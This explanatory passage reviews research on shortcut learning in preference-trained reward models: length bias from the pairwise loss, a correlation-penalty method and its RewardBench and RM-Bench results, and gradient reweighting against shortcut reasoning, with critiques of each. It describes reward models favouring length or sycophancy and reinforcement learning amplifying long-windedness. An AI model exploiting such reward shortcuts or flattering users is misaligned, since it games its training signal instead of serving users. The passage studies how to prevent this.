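When no program can check an answer, developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people have chosen the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is cross-entropy applied to the difference between the two rewards. If people tend to choose longer responses, the reward model can lower this loss by rewarding length. Reinforcement learning then strengthens long-windedness in the model that it trains.

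Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add a penalty on the correlation between the reward and features that might serve as shortcuts. For features $\phi_j$, their objective is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_i - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\phi_j)^2,$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the difference in reward for pair $i$, and $K_i$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting $K_i$ gives more weight to pairs that the features can't explain. Because $\lambda_1$ never exceeded 0.1, this changes a pair's weight by at most about 10%, so the correlation penalty probably does most of the work.

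A program measured the length and variety of vocabulary of responses, and GPT-4o rated qualities such as sycophancy (how much a response flatters or agrees with the user). On RewardBench, the new reward model chose the better response 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a model of the same size trained with the usual loss and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which contains misleading differences in style, it averaged 71.0%, and the next best model averaged 70.1%. Its rewards on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while those of the model trained with the usual loss correlated strongly with length.

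However, the new model scored 46.9%, below chance, on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. A reward can have zero correlation with a feature and still depend on it, for example by favouring medium-length responses over both short and long ones. The penalty can also remove legitimate evidence, because GPT-4o's ratings included helpfulness, which a reward model should reward.

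### Reweighting examples by their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to identify individual training examples that promote a shortcut. They use supervised training, in which each example contains reasoning steps and an answer. For each example, they compute $A$, the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient on validation examples that follow the intended rule, and $R$, the share of the gradient's size that comes from the answer. A low $A$ or a high $R$ suggests a shortcut. With their chosen settings, the example's weight is

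$$w = e^{-3S}, \qquad S = \max(0,\, 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\, R - 0.5).$$

An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.7$ has $S = 0.6$ and a weight of 0.17. A second step, *gradient surgery*, changes the direction of suspect gradients. For poorly aligned examples, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This helps when the two gradients point in opposite directions, but when $A$ is between 0 and 0.3, it removes the part that would have improved validation performance.

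In the mathematical task, a transformer with 3.2 million parameters had to decide whether $a + b$ is at least 10. The shortcut was to check whether $a$ is at least 5, and 70% of the 2,000 training examples followed it. On test examples where the shortcut was wrong, accuracy rose from 3.2% with default training to 95.8%. The averages over this task and two others with invented financial and causal rules were:

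| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The method had valuable extra information, because all 500 validation examples for each task followed the intended rule. None of the eleven methods compared simply trained on those examples, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the gradient analysis and how much from the clean examples.
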